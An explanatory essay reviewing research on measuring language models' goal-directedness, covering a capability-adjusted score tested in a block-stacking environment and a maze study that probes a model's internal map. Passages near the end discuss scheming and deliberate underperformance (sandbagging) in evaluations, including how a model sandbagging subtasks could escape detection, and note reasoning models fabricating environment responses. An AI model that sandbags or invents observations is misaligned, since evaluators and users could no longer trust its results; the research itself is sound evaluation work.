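E[R_π] is the average return, or total reward, that the model earns on the task. E[R_π₀] is the average return from a random choice. E[R_π*c] is the average return of an imaginary agent that has the model's capabilities, c, and uses them fully. The numerator is the model's improvement over chance, and the denominator is the improvement its capabilities allow.

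In this example with invented numbers, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, each with a random height between 5 and 10 cm.

1. The blocks average 7.5 cm, so a random two-block tower averages 15.0 cm.
2. Tests of how accurately the model estimates heights predict that it could average 17.2 cm.
3. The towers it builds average 16.5 cm.
4. GD is (16.5 − 15.0) / (17.2 − 15.0) = 1.5 / 2.2, or 0.68.

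The two tallest of five such blocks add up to 17.5 cm on average. An ordinary performance score, with random choice at 0 and perfect choice at 1, would therefore be 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.60. Another model might also average 16.5 cm, but estimate heights so badly that this is the best average we could expect from it. Its performance score would also be 0.60, but its GD would be 1.

A GD of 1 means the model does as well as its measured capabilities predict, and a GD of 0 means it does no better than random. A negative score means worse than random, perhaps because the model has misunderstood the goal or is pursuing a different one. A score above 1 means the model does better than predicted, either by luck or because the tests underestimated its capabilities.

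Scores become unstable when a model's capabilities barely exceed chance. If the tests predict 15.2 cm in the example above, a model that averages 15.4 cm has a GD of 2, and one that averages 14.9 cm has a GD of −0.5.

### Four tasks with blocks

Everitt and colleagues ran their experiments in Blocksworld, a simple simulated environment with blocks on a table. The model gives one command per reply, such as to pick up a block or stack it on another, and it can reason in writing before each command. The experiments include four main tasks.

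| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them |
| Cognitive Effort | Read the blocks' heights and name the best way to divide all of them between two towers |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, but also build the towers |
| Combined Task | Measure the blocks, choose the best division and build the towers |

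The measurements are noisy. In one published run, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash measured a block 5.28 cm high five times and got 4.93, 6.46, 5.00, 4.04 and 4.75 cm. The average, 5.04 cm, is closer to the true height than any single reading. If the errors are independent, taking four times as many readings halves the typical error of the average. The instructions don't limit the number of measurements, so a model can keep improving its estimate by taking more readings.

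In the two-tower task, the model should make the shorter tower as tall as possible. There are 3 ways to divide three blocks, 7 ways to divide four and 15 ways to divide five, so a model could check them all. Everitt and colleagues encourage this in the prompt by describing the problem as NP-complete (no known method is always fast) and telling the model that it effectively has to assess every arrangement. They added this hint because, without it, no model reliably accounted for the possibility that its first guess was not the best.

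The Plan and Execute task and the Combined Task also include disturbances. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each status update has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues included these because people pursuing a goal keep going despite setbacks and distractions.

To find out what a model can do, they tested it separately on five subtasks:

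1. Height Estimation: estimate the height of one block by measuring it. They recorded the error.
2. Generate Configurations: list the possible arrangements, one per reply. They recorded how many the model found.
3. Evaluate Configurations: calculate the height of the lower tower in a given arrangement. They recorded the error.
4. Select Configuration: choose the best arrangement from a list that includes the height of each lower tower. They recorded how many blocks one would have to move to turn the model's choice into the best one.
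5. Execution: build a specified arrangement despite the disturbances. They recorded how many blocks ended up in the wrong tower.

### Predicting what the model could do

The subtask results don't directly show how high a tower the model could build. Everitt and colleagues estimate this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs and averages the results. For the Combined Task, each round works as follows:

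1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's actual runs.
2. Add an error to each height, drawn at random from the model's Height Estimation results.
3. Draw a number m from its Generate Configurations results, and pick m arrangements at random as the ones it might have thought of.
4. Calculate the height of each arrangement's lower tower from the estimated heights, add an error drawn from the model's Evaluate Configurations results, and keep the arrangement that then looks best.
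5. Move as many blocks as the model typically got wrong in Select Configuration, then do the same for Execution.
6. Record the true height of the lower tower.

The average over 10,000 rounds is E[R_π*c]. The simulations for Cognitive Effort and Plan and Execute leave out measurement errors, since the model already knows the heights. The Cognitive Effort simulation also leaves out building errors, since the model only has to name an arrangement. The random baseline for these tasks is an arrangement picked at random from all possible arrangements. This baseline is higher than one based on random commands, which might never produce two towers.

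The simulation for Information Gathering is simpler. The task has only one subtask, and someone replying to Thomas Kwa's short online commentary on the work, *GDM paper*, didn't see how the calculation could work in that case. The simulation uses the subtask once for every block. With five blocks, it draws five estimation errors, adds them to the true heights, and stacks the two blocks that then appear tallest. A model with large errors will sometimes pick the wrong blocks, and the simulation calculates how much shorter the stack should be as a result.

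The predictions can be too low. In one run of Cognitive Effort, the blocks were 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 cm high. Each possible arrangement stacks two blocks and leaves the third as the lower tower, so the lower tower averages 7.88 cm if the choice is random. Suppose a model listed only two of the three arrangements in the subtask but made no other mistakes. The simulation then gives it two random arrangements, which include the best one two times out of three, and predicts an average of 8.87 cm. If the model always submits the best arrangement, its GD is 1.47 / 0.99, or about 1.49. This could easily happen if the model lists promising arrangements first, because the simulation assumes it lists them in random order.

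### How much of their capabilities the models used

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. They excluded runs that weren't finished within a reasonable number of steps, usually around a hundred, and dropped models from tasks those models had failed to understand. Cognitive Effort was the only task that all eight completed. The exclusions mostly affected the smaller models and may have made them look more goal-directed than they were.

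Most models fell short of a GD of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Kwa put the two leading models above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. Several models used their capabilities fully on Cognitive Effort. On Information Gathering and the Combined Task, even the leading two seemed to fall slightly short, but their scores were too close to 1 for Everitt and colleagues to be certain.

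The clearest shortfall was in measuring. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when it had to build something afterward than when its only goal was to estimate a height. The drop was about the same whichever larger task the measurements were for. In one run of the Combined Task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each. It then proceeded "for now" and built a suboptimal tower.

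Taking fewer measurements isn't necessarily a sign of low effort, though. Picking the two tallest blocks doesn't require precise heights for the others. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, then measured only the two that seemed tallest three more times. It built the best possible tower with an average of 2.5 measurements per block. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that fewer measurements would be justified if the models still arranged the blocks optimally, but most of the models didn't.

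The results for building were different. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high GD because they built about as accurately in the larger task as in the subtask, although no model did Plan and Execute perfectly. Everitt and colleagues wonder whether these models become less impatient when a subtask comes last. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had lower GD because they were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute.

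The models' ranking by GD was only weakly related to their ranking by results, which is the best evidence that GD differs from task performance. The GD ranking was also roughly the same on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a somewhat general property of a model. But the Combined Task includes the work of the other three, and performance on it is predicted from the same subtask results, so an error in estimating one capability could affect a model's GD on several tasks in the same way.

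### Persistence and encouragement

Everitt and colleagues compared GD with two measures of persistence. In the Falling Tower task, a model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapses at a certain height. The model is then told that strong winds are making construction difficult and that it can stop or start again. An early version of GPT-4 Turbo stopped after its tower fell at five blocks. Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower fell at eleven blocks, but the model started again and stacked all 15.

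Models with higher GD generally reached greater heights, except for the Gemini models, which made up three of the eight models in the main experiments. Stopping is also ambiguous in this task. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that building a tower might not be feasible in such wind, which was a reasonable conclusion from the message it had received. A model that stops because it predicts another collapse may be as goal-directed as one that tries again.

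The other measure was how many measurements the model took in the Height Estimation subtask. The second measurement may change the model's estimate noticeably, but the hundredth will hardly matter. Psychologists use a similar method with people in progressive ratio tasks, where participants can stop at any time and continuing brings smaller and smaller returns. The median number of measurements increased with GD, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

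Everitt and colleagues used the median number of measurements because the weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the measuring command. These runs inflate the average, which was much more weakly related to GD. A count alone doesn't show whether a model is stuck in a loop or measuring again to improve its estimate, just as a rat's repeated visits to the same corner of a maze don't show whether it is looking for food or acting out of habit.

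They also tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's motivation directly by adding a sentence to its system prompt. They either encouraged it to "really go for it" or told it that its answer didn't matter and asked why it should bother. The encouragement improved its performance on Information Gathering and the discouragement worsened it, especially with five blocks. Since neither sentence added information about how to do the task, this supports the view that lack of effort was part of the problem.

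According to Everitt and colleagues, the encouraged model still performed far below what its capabilities predicted. That is hard to reconcile with their remark that the same model came close to full goal-directedness on the same task. The shortfall may have been mainly in the five-block version, which the overall score averages with the easier ones. The effect of the prompts also varied between runs. In the published examples, which are Height Estimation runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash took five measurements whether the prompt was encouraging or discouraging.

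### Do subtasks reveal a model's full capabilities?

GD relies on the assumption that a model needs less motivation for a small subtask than for a larger task. If the model makes little effort on both, its measured capabilities will be too low and its GD too high. A model that measured every block once, whatever the task, would have a GD of about 1 on Information Gathering, as would a model that measured every block a hundred times.

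This problem is clearest in Height Estimation, where the model's error counts as a limit on its capabilities even though the model could reduce the error by taking more measurements. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged three readings and stopped, although it could have taken thirty, and its estimate was 0.20 cm too low. Everitt and colleagues also use the number of readings in this subtask as a sign of persistence, so they treat stopping early partly as a lack of capability and partly as a lack of motivation.

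GD is therefore more accurately described as comparing a model's effort on small tasks with its effort on larger ones. This makes it more interesting that persistent models, which take more measurements, generally had higher GD. Taking more measurements in the subtask raises a model's predicted performance, which lowers its GD unless it also does better on the larger task, so the formula would tend to give persistent models lower scores.

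Everitt and colleagues argue that their results support the assumption about motivation. They reason that if the subtasks had demanded as much motivation as the larger tasks, the models would have had a GD of 1, or text length would have explained the difference. The results suggest that several models made less use of their abilities in the larger tasks. But they don't show that any model made its best effort on the subtasks, which the formula's denominator requires.

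The opposite bias is also possible. A model might put more effort into a large task than a small one, or notice a mistake in one part of the large task while working on another. Everitt and colleagues revised their prompts repeatedly to reduce this effect. One could test the assumption more directly by running the subtasks with encouraging prompts, or by requiring a minimum number of measurements. If a model's estimates then became much more accurate, its original subtask results had understated its capabilities.

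### Planning failures and long contexts

A model may have all the skills a task requires and still not know how to combine them. A low GD would then reflect a lack of planning ability. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always understood the general approach, for example that they first had to measure the blocks and then consider different ways to stack them.

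In one published run of the Combined Task, Gemini 1.5 Flash estimated that its three blocks were about 6, 8 and 6 cm high and concluded that it should put the tallest block with one of the others. That leaves a lower tower of 6 cm, whereas leaving the tallest block alone would have made it 8 cm. The model could probably have found the better arrangement by comparing all three. It is difficult to tell whether it was unwilling to compare them or didn't detect that its plan was wrong.

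In one run of Plan and Execute, the model correctly decided to leave the tallest block alone and stack the other two. After a random action interrupted it, the model instead stacked the tallest block on one of the others. When a Wikipedia passage about language models appeared, it praised the explanation and said its task was complete. The shorter of its two towers was 5.10 cm high, when its original plan would have given 8.86 cm. A random arrangement of the same blocks would average 7.38 cm. A person who did this would seem confused or absent-minded, and only absent-mindedness has much to do with motivation.

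In experiments on simpler problems, models have sometimes had trouble combining skills. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave models examples of two simple tasks and of a composite task that required both. When asked to do the composite task, the models often performed only one of the simple ones. On a task that combined opposites with swapping, adding more examples of one simple task made three models more likely to perform that task and less likely to do the composite one. Adding more examples of the composite task had the opposite effect. The models seemed to match the question to whichever kind of example was most common. The models in Blocksworld had no such examples to copy, but the study shows that a model can fail to combine skills for reasons unrelated to effort.

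Long texts are another possible explanation, because language models often perform worse when they have to process more text. The subtasks were short, while a larger task could include dozens of commands and responses. Everitt and colleagues tested this by taking the three Gemini models through the subtasks in a single conversation. They asked for the height of each block in turn and then told the model to build the towers. The conversation was at least as long as in the original task, but the models generally did better. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception, doing worse with long texts in the Combined Task when there were four or more blocks and, unexpectedly, in Information Gathering with three.

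This makes it unlikely that the length of the text was the main problem for the other two Gemini models. It doesn't rule out a planning problem, because the step-by-step instructions also provided a plan, so the model no longer had to decide to measure every block carefully before building. A better test would give the model the complete plan at the start and leave it to carry out the steps. If it still took too few measurements, poor planning would be a less likely explanation.

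Arghal and colleagues group GD with other behavioral measures and warn that a model's capabilities can confound such measures. Everitt and colleagues designed GD to remove that confound. It does so for the capabilities that the five subtasks test, but not for the ability to combine them, which none of the subtasks tests.

### Competing goals

Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish tasks promptly. They have also trained many models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Everitt and colleagues point out that a preference for finishing promptly could conflict with stacking blocks as precisely as possible. They compare this to how people and animals always weigh their explicit goals against background goals such as saving energy.

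"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" argues that measuring how motivated models are to pursue a given goal is still useful if they also have intrinsic goals. That is true if a developer wants to know how much effort a model will put into a user's task. But a low score doesn't show that the model is bad at pursuing goals in general. A model that stops measuring in order to finish quickly may be pursuing an intrinsic goal very consistently, yet it could have the same GD as a model that stops at random and isn't pursuing any goal well.

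The two goals in the experiment also call for different amounts of precision. In Height Estimation, the model has to find the true height of a block. In Information Gathering, it has to build a high tower, and a rough estimate is often enough for that. A model trained to save its users' time might reasonably stop measuring sooner in Information Gathering. Researchers could test this by stating a penalty for each measurement and a reward for each centimeter of tower height. If the models then took roughly the right number of measurements, the original shortfall probably came from a guess about what the user wanted.

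### Which tasks and models it can cover

The method works only for tasks that divide into subtasks, and researchers need a way to calculate how well a model with given subtask results would do on the whole task. This is possible for stacking five blocks but much harder for running a business, where nobody can list all the options or say exactly how one mistake affects the next decision.

A model can appear fully goal-directed when a task is broken into one set of subtasks but not when it is broken into another, so a single score of 1 doesn't prove that the model used all its capabilities. Everitt and colleagues think the best tests are tasks that a model can solve only by using everything it can do.

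For tasks that don't divide neatly, Everitt and colleagues assume that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model, so that measuring it on some tasks is informative about others. The similar rankings support this within Blocksworld. Experiments on six families of language models also provide some encouraging evidence about propensities in general. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on other tasks, and combining them with capabilities gave better predictions than either did alone. But those experiments didn't use GD. Everitt and colleagues would like to measure GD on hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields before calling it a robust concept with predictive power.

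Everitt and colleagues also left reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, out of their results. They tried some, but couldn't evaluate them systematically because the models often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for the real ones. For example, a model might make up a block's measurement and then use that number.

The lack of tests on reasoning models is a serious gap, because these models differ from the tested ones in the respect that seemed to matter most. Training them to work longer on a problem might make them check more arrangements and take more measurements, which would raise GD. It would also improve their subtask results, which would raise the standard used to calculate GD. The existing results don't show which effect would be larger.

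### Too close to the ceiling

Kwa's main criticism was that the benchmark was already mostly saturated. If Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are above 95%, a later model can't score much higher. The person who replied to Kwa agreed and found it interesting that Everitt and colleagues had instead emphasized that the models weren't fully goal-directed.

Most of the models clearly fell short on simple tasks with at most five blocks, which is surprising if one expects a model to try its best whenever asked. But the tasks are poorly suited to tracking progress, because the best models fall well short on hardly any of them. Adding blocks might help, since the number of arrangements roughly doubles with each one, but it would also leave more room for planning errors, which GD can't separate from a lack of effort.

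The first of three uses Kwa considered for the measure was forecasting when models might become capable of scheming, which means pretending to share their developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. He thought saturation ruled this out, and he also suspected that scheming requires a different kind of goal-directedness, one more closely tied to instrumental reasoning. Measuring a block a fifth time is evidence of a model's diligence, but it is little evidence of whether the model would acquire resources or hide its intentions to help it reach a distant goal.

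He was more optimistic about using GD to find models that don't use their full capabilities in evaluations, including models that deliberately do badly (sandbagging). An unexpectedly low GD could be a warning sign of this, but only if the model does better on the subtasks than on the task as a whole. If a model deliberately did badly on both, its measured capabilities would also be low, and its GD could be close to 1.

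Everitt and colleagues also discuss the risk that developers could use a convenient measure of goal-directedness to train models to be more goal-directed, which might make the models more dangerous. They decided that the benefit of understanding models' goal-directedness more clearly outweighed this risk, partly because developers already have many reasons to increase it. They also hope the measure will help developers build less agentic models where that is safer.

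Nobody seems to have published GD scores for models released in 2026 or repeated the experiments with reasoning models. The newest model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, so the study's finding that most models don't use their full capabilities may not hold for current models.

### Did earlier work confuse goal-directedness with performance?

Everitt and colleagues argue that earlier work equated goal-directedness with performance. They describe their work as the first to empirically establish a concept of goal-directedness for language models that is clearly distinct from task performance.

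The criticism applies to *[Interim research report] Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, which deliberately gave more weight to competence than to intention. It applies less well to MEG, which Everitt helped to develop. In MEG, MacDermott and colleagues score how well a goal predicts behavior, not whether the goal is achieved, so even a mouse that always runs away from the cheese can get the maximum score.

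The criticism still has some basis. Two mice that each reach the cheese 80% of the time get the same MEG, 0.19 nats, even if one has a poor sense of smell and the other is only mildly interested in cheese. GD was designed to distinguish such cases.

But MEG can also tell them apart if the observer includes the mouse's limitations in the description of the environment. Suppose the mouse smells the cheese on the correct side 80% of the time and always goes where the smell seems to come from. The mouse seems to make mistakes if the observer records where the cheese is. If she instead records what the mouse smells, it always takes the action with the higher expected utility, and its score rises from 0.19 to 0.69 nats, the maximum. To do this, she needs to know how accurate the mouse's sense of smell is, which she could measure with separate tests like those in Blocksworld. Limits on thinking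 are harder to include because MEG's predictions use the correct expected utility of each action, even for a model that can think of only four of the fifteen possible arrangements.

The claim is clearly wrong about Adam Shimi if it extends to conceptual work, since he argued in *Focus* that a system can pursue a goal without being good at achieving it. His example was AlphaGo, a Go program that consistently loses to its stronger successor, AlphaZero, yet seems to be trying to win as much as it ever did.

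Shimi also proposed formalizing this by training policies to pursue a goal with different amounts of computing resources, from very little to a great deal, and then measuring how close a system's policy is to any of them. A weak player could still count as highly focused on winning if its policy resembled one that had received little training. One reader agreed that goal-directedness shouldn't require full competence but doubted this method, because policies trained this way usually generalize badly, while goal-directed systems should adapt to new situations.

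Shimi's proposal and GD both compare a system with what a limited agent would do if it were pursuing the goal. Shimi didn't test his proposal on language models, so Everitt and colleagues can still claim to be the first to do so empirically. Measuring a model's own capabilities is also more practical than training a family of policies for every goal.

AlphaGo's defeats show a limitation of GD, however. If the only reward is for winning, AlphaGo gets no reward against AlphaZero, and neither does a random player or an agent that fully uses AlphaGo's capabilities. GD's numerator and denominator are then both zero, so GD is undefined. Researchers could avoid this by choosing a weaker opponent or giving partial credit for a close game. Without such a change, GD can't be used to detect that a system is trying when the goal is entirely beyond its abilities, which is the case Shimi most wanted a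 definition to cover.

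## Comparing an agent's actions with the optimal path and with its own beliefs

Arghal and colleagues point out that an AI agent can fail to reach a goal because it has false beliefs, lacks the ability, or is pursuing a different goal, and that an observer may not be able to tell which. GD corrects for a lack of ability. Their study, released in February 2026 and revised in May for the ICML machine-learning conference, tries to correct for false beliefs. They first score a model's moves against the shortest path to a goal. Then they try to infer from the model's internal activity where it believed the goal was, and score the same moves again on that basis.

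### Three scores for a path

The model, GPT-OSS-20B, steers an agent up, down, left or right through a square grid. Before each move, it gets the whole grid as text, so it doesn't have to explore or remember anything. It is also told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding the parts of the grid that the agent hadn't seen, but GPT-OSS-20B kept backtracking and heading for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same, so they left that version for later.

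The grids measure 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on each side and have six wall densities, from completely open to a maze without loops. Each combination of size and density has 10 random grids, with 10 runs on each grid, or 3,000 runs in total. A run ends in failure if it takes more than 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest path. The model ran with "low" reasoning effort, because otherwise it didn't finish reasoning on large, dense grids even with 10,000 tokens.

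*Per-action accuracy* is the fraction of an agent's moves that lie on a shortest path from its position at the time. An agent that makes 8 such moves out of 10 has an accuracy of 0.8.

*Action entropy* measures how much the agent's choices vary. For each square, the researchers count how often the agent made each move there over all runs on that grid, calculate the entropy of those proportions, and average over the squares it visited. If the agent went up eight times and right twice from a square, the entropy for that square is 0.72 bits. They don't use the probability the model assigns to each move, because once it has finished reasoning, the chosen move has a probability close to 1. A square that the agent visits only once always has an entropy of zero, so the score can make the agent look more certain than it is on squares it rarely visits.

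*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares the agent's proportions, P, with those of the optimal policy, Q:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no moves in common. Suppose the only good move is up, and the agent goes up 80% of the time and right 20%. The average of the two distributions is 90% up and 10% right, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Subtracting half the entropy of the agent's distribution, which is 0.72 bits, leaves a divergence of 0.11 bits.

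When several moves are equally good, an agent can get a poor score without making any mistakes, because the researchers define the optimal policy as choosing each of them with equal probability. If up and right are both on a shortest path, an agent that always goes up has a divergence of 0.31 bits. That is almost three times the divergence of the agent in the previous example, which makes a mistake every fifth time.

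### Harder grids, turned grids

Accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes without loops, while entropy and divergence rose. The agent also did worse when it was farther from the goal, but after Arghal and colleagues controlled for size and density, distance mattered mainly on the two largest grid sizes.

Part of the fall in accuracy comes from a lower random baseline. On an open grid with the goal up and to the right, two of the four moves are correct, so a random choice would be right half the time. In a maze without loops, only one move is correct at each step, so this falls to a quarter. Per-action accuracy, unlike GD, doesn't subtract the random baseline. Still, the decline on the bigger grids is too large for the baseline alone to explain. We would expect such a decline from an agent that is trying to reach the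 goal with limited ability, but we would also expect it in any performance score, so it is weak evidence of goal-directedness in particular.

The researchers therefore tested whether the agent's behavior depends on details that shouldn't matter. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest path. Across 300 pairs of grids, no change made a significant difference to accuracy or to how often the agent reached the goal (p-values from 0.18 to 0.95).

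They take this as a sign that the agent responds to the structure of the task. The test may be too weak to show that, because it checks whether scores shift in one direction on average. An agent that is good at going up and bad at going down would score higher on some rotated grids and lower on others. If the original grids already pointed in every direction equally often, these changes would cancel out, however strong the agent's bias. A better test would measure the absolute change in each grid's score and compare it with the change between two sets of runs on the same grid.

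### A useless key

In three further experiments, the grid contained a key. In the first, the agent had to pick up the key to open a door on the way to the goal. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. This is good evidence that the model can pursue an instrumental goal, at least when the prompt explains how the key works.

In the second experiment there was no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. Such moves were rare, since the agent's accuracy was 97.2%. The 75% is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because every step on a grid brings the agent either nearer to the key or farther from it, so even aimless mistakes would often be steps toward it. The 17% pickup rate is more informative, because in those runs the agent went out of its way to get the key.

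In the third experiment, the agent had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward the key, but they don't report how often the agent took that route when the key wasn't there. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without. With about 100 runs of each kind, that gap could easily be due to chance.

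They suspect that the model learned to associate keys with goals from its training data, since collecting keys is common in games. If so, pursuing the key would be a small example of an intrinsic goal interfering with a given one. But the prompt may be partly responsible. The prompt they published for these experiments describes the key as something that can unlock doors, reports whether the agent is carrying it, and includes a reminder, marked as important, to pick it up before trying to open a door. A model that processed these instructions superficially might move toward the key even without any such association. Removing the instructions about keys, or replacing the key with a meaningless symbol, would help separate the two explanations.

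### What behavior can reveal about beliefs

For any wrong move, we can imagine a map on which it would have been right, just as Shah could write down a utility function for any policy. An agent that walks away from the goal may believe the goal is on the other side, but this explanation is useful only if there is evidence of that belief besides the move itself.

Observing more behavior doesn't always help. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how far an observer can predict what an agent will do in a new environment after watching it in an old one. They make four assumptions:

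1. The agent behaves as if it were guided by a causal model of the world. This is a way to describe its behavior and implies nothing about how it works inside.
2. It always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
3. Its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the old environment. They call this *grounding*.
4. The observer can see the utility that the agent is maximizing.

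Their main result is that, under these assumptions, an observer can only partly predict from the agent's behavior what it will do in the new environment. They prove exactly when the observer can rule out a decision after someone fixes one of the variables.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the old environment, 40% of patients have normal blood pressure. A works for half of these patients and B works for all of them. Suppose patients now also take a second drug that makes everyone's blood pressure normal. We still can't be sure that the AI will choose B, because the other 60% of patients have never had normal blood pressure and the data don't show how they would respond if they did. The AI might believe that B would then work for all of them and A for none, or the reverse.

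Among the first 40% of patients, B helps more people than A does, by a margin equal to 20% of the whole population. Among the other 60%, the difference could be anything from 60 points in favor of A to 60 points in favor of B. B's total advantage is therefore between −40 and +80 points, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that match all the observations but lead to opposite choices.

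When the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out A only if the worst case for B is better than the best case for A:

P(normal) · success of B > P(normal) · success of A + 1 − P(normal)

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the right side is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the condition fails. If 90% of patients had normal blood pressure to begin with, the two sides would be 0.9 and 0.55, so the condition would hold and the observer could be sure the AI wouldn't choose A. Prediction works better when the new situation was already common in the old environment.

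In other versions, the observer can predict less. If the AI learns that something about patients' blood pressure has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision based on the AI's behavior in the old environment. If the AI pursues a proxy, such as its own idea of health, the possible range of B's advantage gets wider. In one example, the AI's idea of health agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases that the official measure counts as healthy, and the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −40 to −64 points. If nothing connects the proxy to the official measure, the observer can't predict anything.

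Most of the assumptions are generous, yet even an agent that pursues a known goal perfectly can be unpredictable to someone who doesn't know its beliefs. Arghal and colleagues cite this as a reason to look inside a model, and it is a good one when nobody can test the new situation in advance. Otherwise, researchers can also collect more behavior. Bellot and colleagues prove that watching an agent in several environments makes its choices easier to predict, and on a small grid researchers can set up nearly any situation. The grounding assumption also excludes the case that matters most in the maze experiments, in which the agent is wrong about the environment where researchers are observing it.

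### Reading a map from the model's activations

To find out what GPT-OSS-20B believed about the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small neural network used to recover information from a larger one's activations. Xu and Rivera used a similar classifier to detect sparse training. Arghal and colleagues' probe takes the coordinates of one square, along with activations from a middle layer at the last three tokens before the model starts to reason. It then predicts what the square contains, such as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The predictions for all the squares form what the researchers call a *cognitive map*, a term from the psychologist Edward Tolman's work on rats in mazes.

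The probe labeled about 70% of squares correctly, so on a 15 by 15 grid it got roughly 70 of the 225 squares wrong. A simpler, linear probe labeled at most 39% correctly, so the researchers conclude that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

The decoded maps are imprecise. On the largest grids, only 7% of the squares that the probe labeled as the goal were the goal, according to Arghal and colleagues' conference poster. To compare the maps with the agent's moves, they therefore used only the most likely square for the goal and the most likely square for the agent. On the smallest grids, this gave the agent's exact position 83% of the time and the goal's 80% of the time. On the largest, those figures fell to 40% and 20%, though the error was usually no more than a square or two.

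They also decoded the map from activations after the model had finished reasoning, and the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves. After the reasoning, it got the first move right more often than before (54% against 40%), but it got all of the first four right less often (9% against 13%). Both four-move figures are far above the 0.4% expected from random guessing, but paths through a grid often continue in a straight line, so guessing the same direction four times would be a fairer comparison. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from representing the grid's layout to choosing the next move.

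### Mistakes that fit the decoded map

They then calculated the shortest paths on the decoded maps and checked the agent's moves against those paths. The last column of the table gives the share of the agent's mistakes on the true grid that would have been correct on the decoded map.

| Grid size | Correct on the true grid | Correct on the decoded map | Mistakes that fit the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
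| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column averages 57.9%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the agent's failures come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This average gives the smallest grids, where mistakes are rare, as much weight as the largest. The share also depends strongly on wall density. It is 88.4% on the sparsest grids that produced any mistakes but only 37.4% in mazes without loops, where a third of the agent's moves were wrong. Averaging over densities instead, with each weighted by its error rate, gives about 51%.

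A probe error can look exactly like a false belief of the model. Suppose the model represents the goal's location correctly but moves the wrong way because of bad reasoning. If the probe wrongly places the goal on that side, the move will count as correct on the decoded map. A mistake can count as correct only if the decoded map differs from the true grid, but the map doesn't have to match the model's beliefs. One or two of the four moves are usually optimal on any map, so a quarter to a half of the mistakes might count as correct even on a map unrelated to those beliefs. The 37.4% for mazes is within that range.

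At every grid size, the agent's moves were less accurate on the decoded map than on the true grid. If the agent had been acting on the decoded map, its moves should have been at least as accurate there. Of the moves that were wrong on the map, a reported 86.6% were right on the true grid at the smallest size and 61.1% at the largest. These figures imply that in every 1,000 moves on the smallest grids, the agent made about 27 mistakes, of which 13 fit the map. About 99 moves were wrong on the map, but about 86 of those were right on the true grid. An agent that believed the map would have had to make those 86 moves by accident. On the largest grids, about 128 mistakes per 1,000 moves fit the map, and about 131 correct moves did not.

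Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing one square each for the agent and the goal loses the uncertainty in the decoded map. On their poster, they allow up to ten likely positions for each, and the maps then fit more of the agent's moves. But this would happen with almost any map, because nearly every direction leads toward one of ten possible goals in different places. In their paper, they had called a similar method rather loose and decided against it.

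The model also doesn't need to store the grid in the three tokens that the probe reads, because it can refer back to the whole grid in its prompt while reasoning. The decoded map may therefore be only a rough summary that the model makes before it starts reasoning. Comparing the map with the model's written reasoning would be a simple check. If the model writes that the goal is in the third row and the probe puts it in the sixth, the probe is probably wrong.

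### Changing the activations

A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. *Activation patching* tests whether the network uses it by replacing some of the activations from one run with those from another. Arghal and colleagues used pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. On each grid, the agent made a correct move that would have been wrong on the other. If the replaced activations determined the agent's belief about where it was going, the agent should have switched to the move it made on the other grid.

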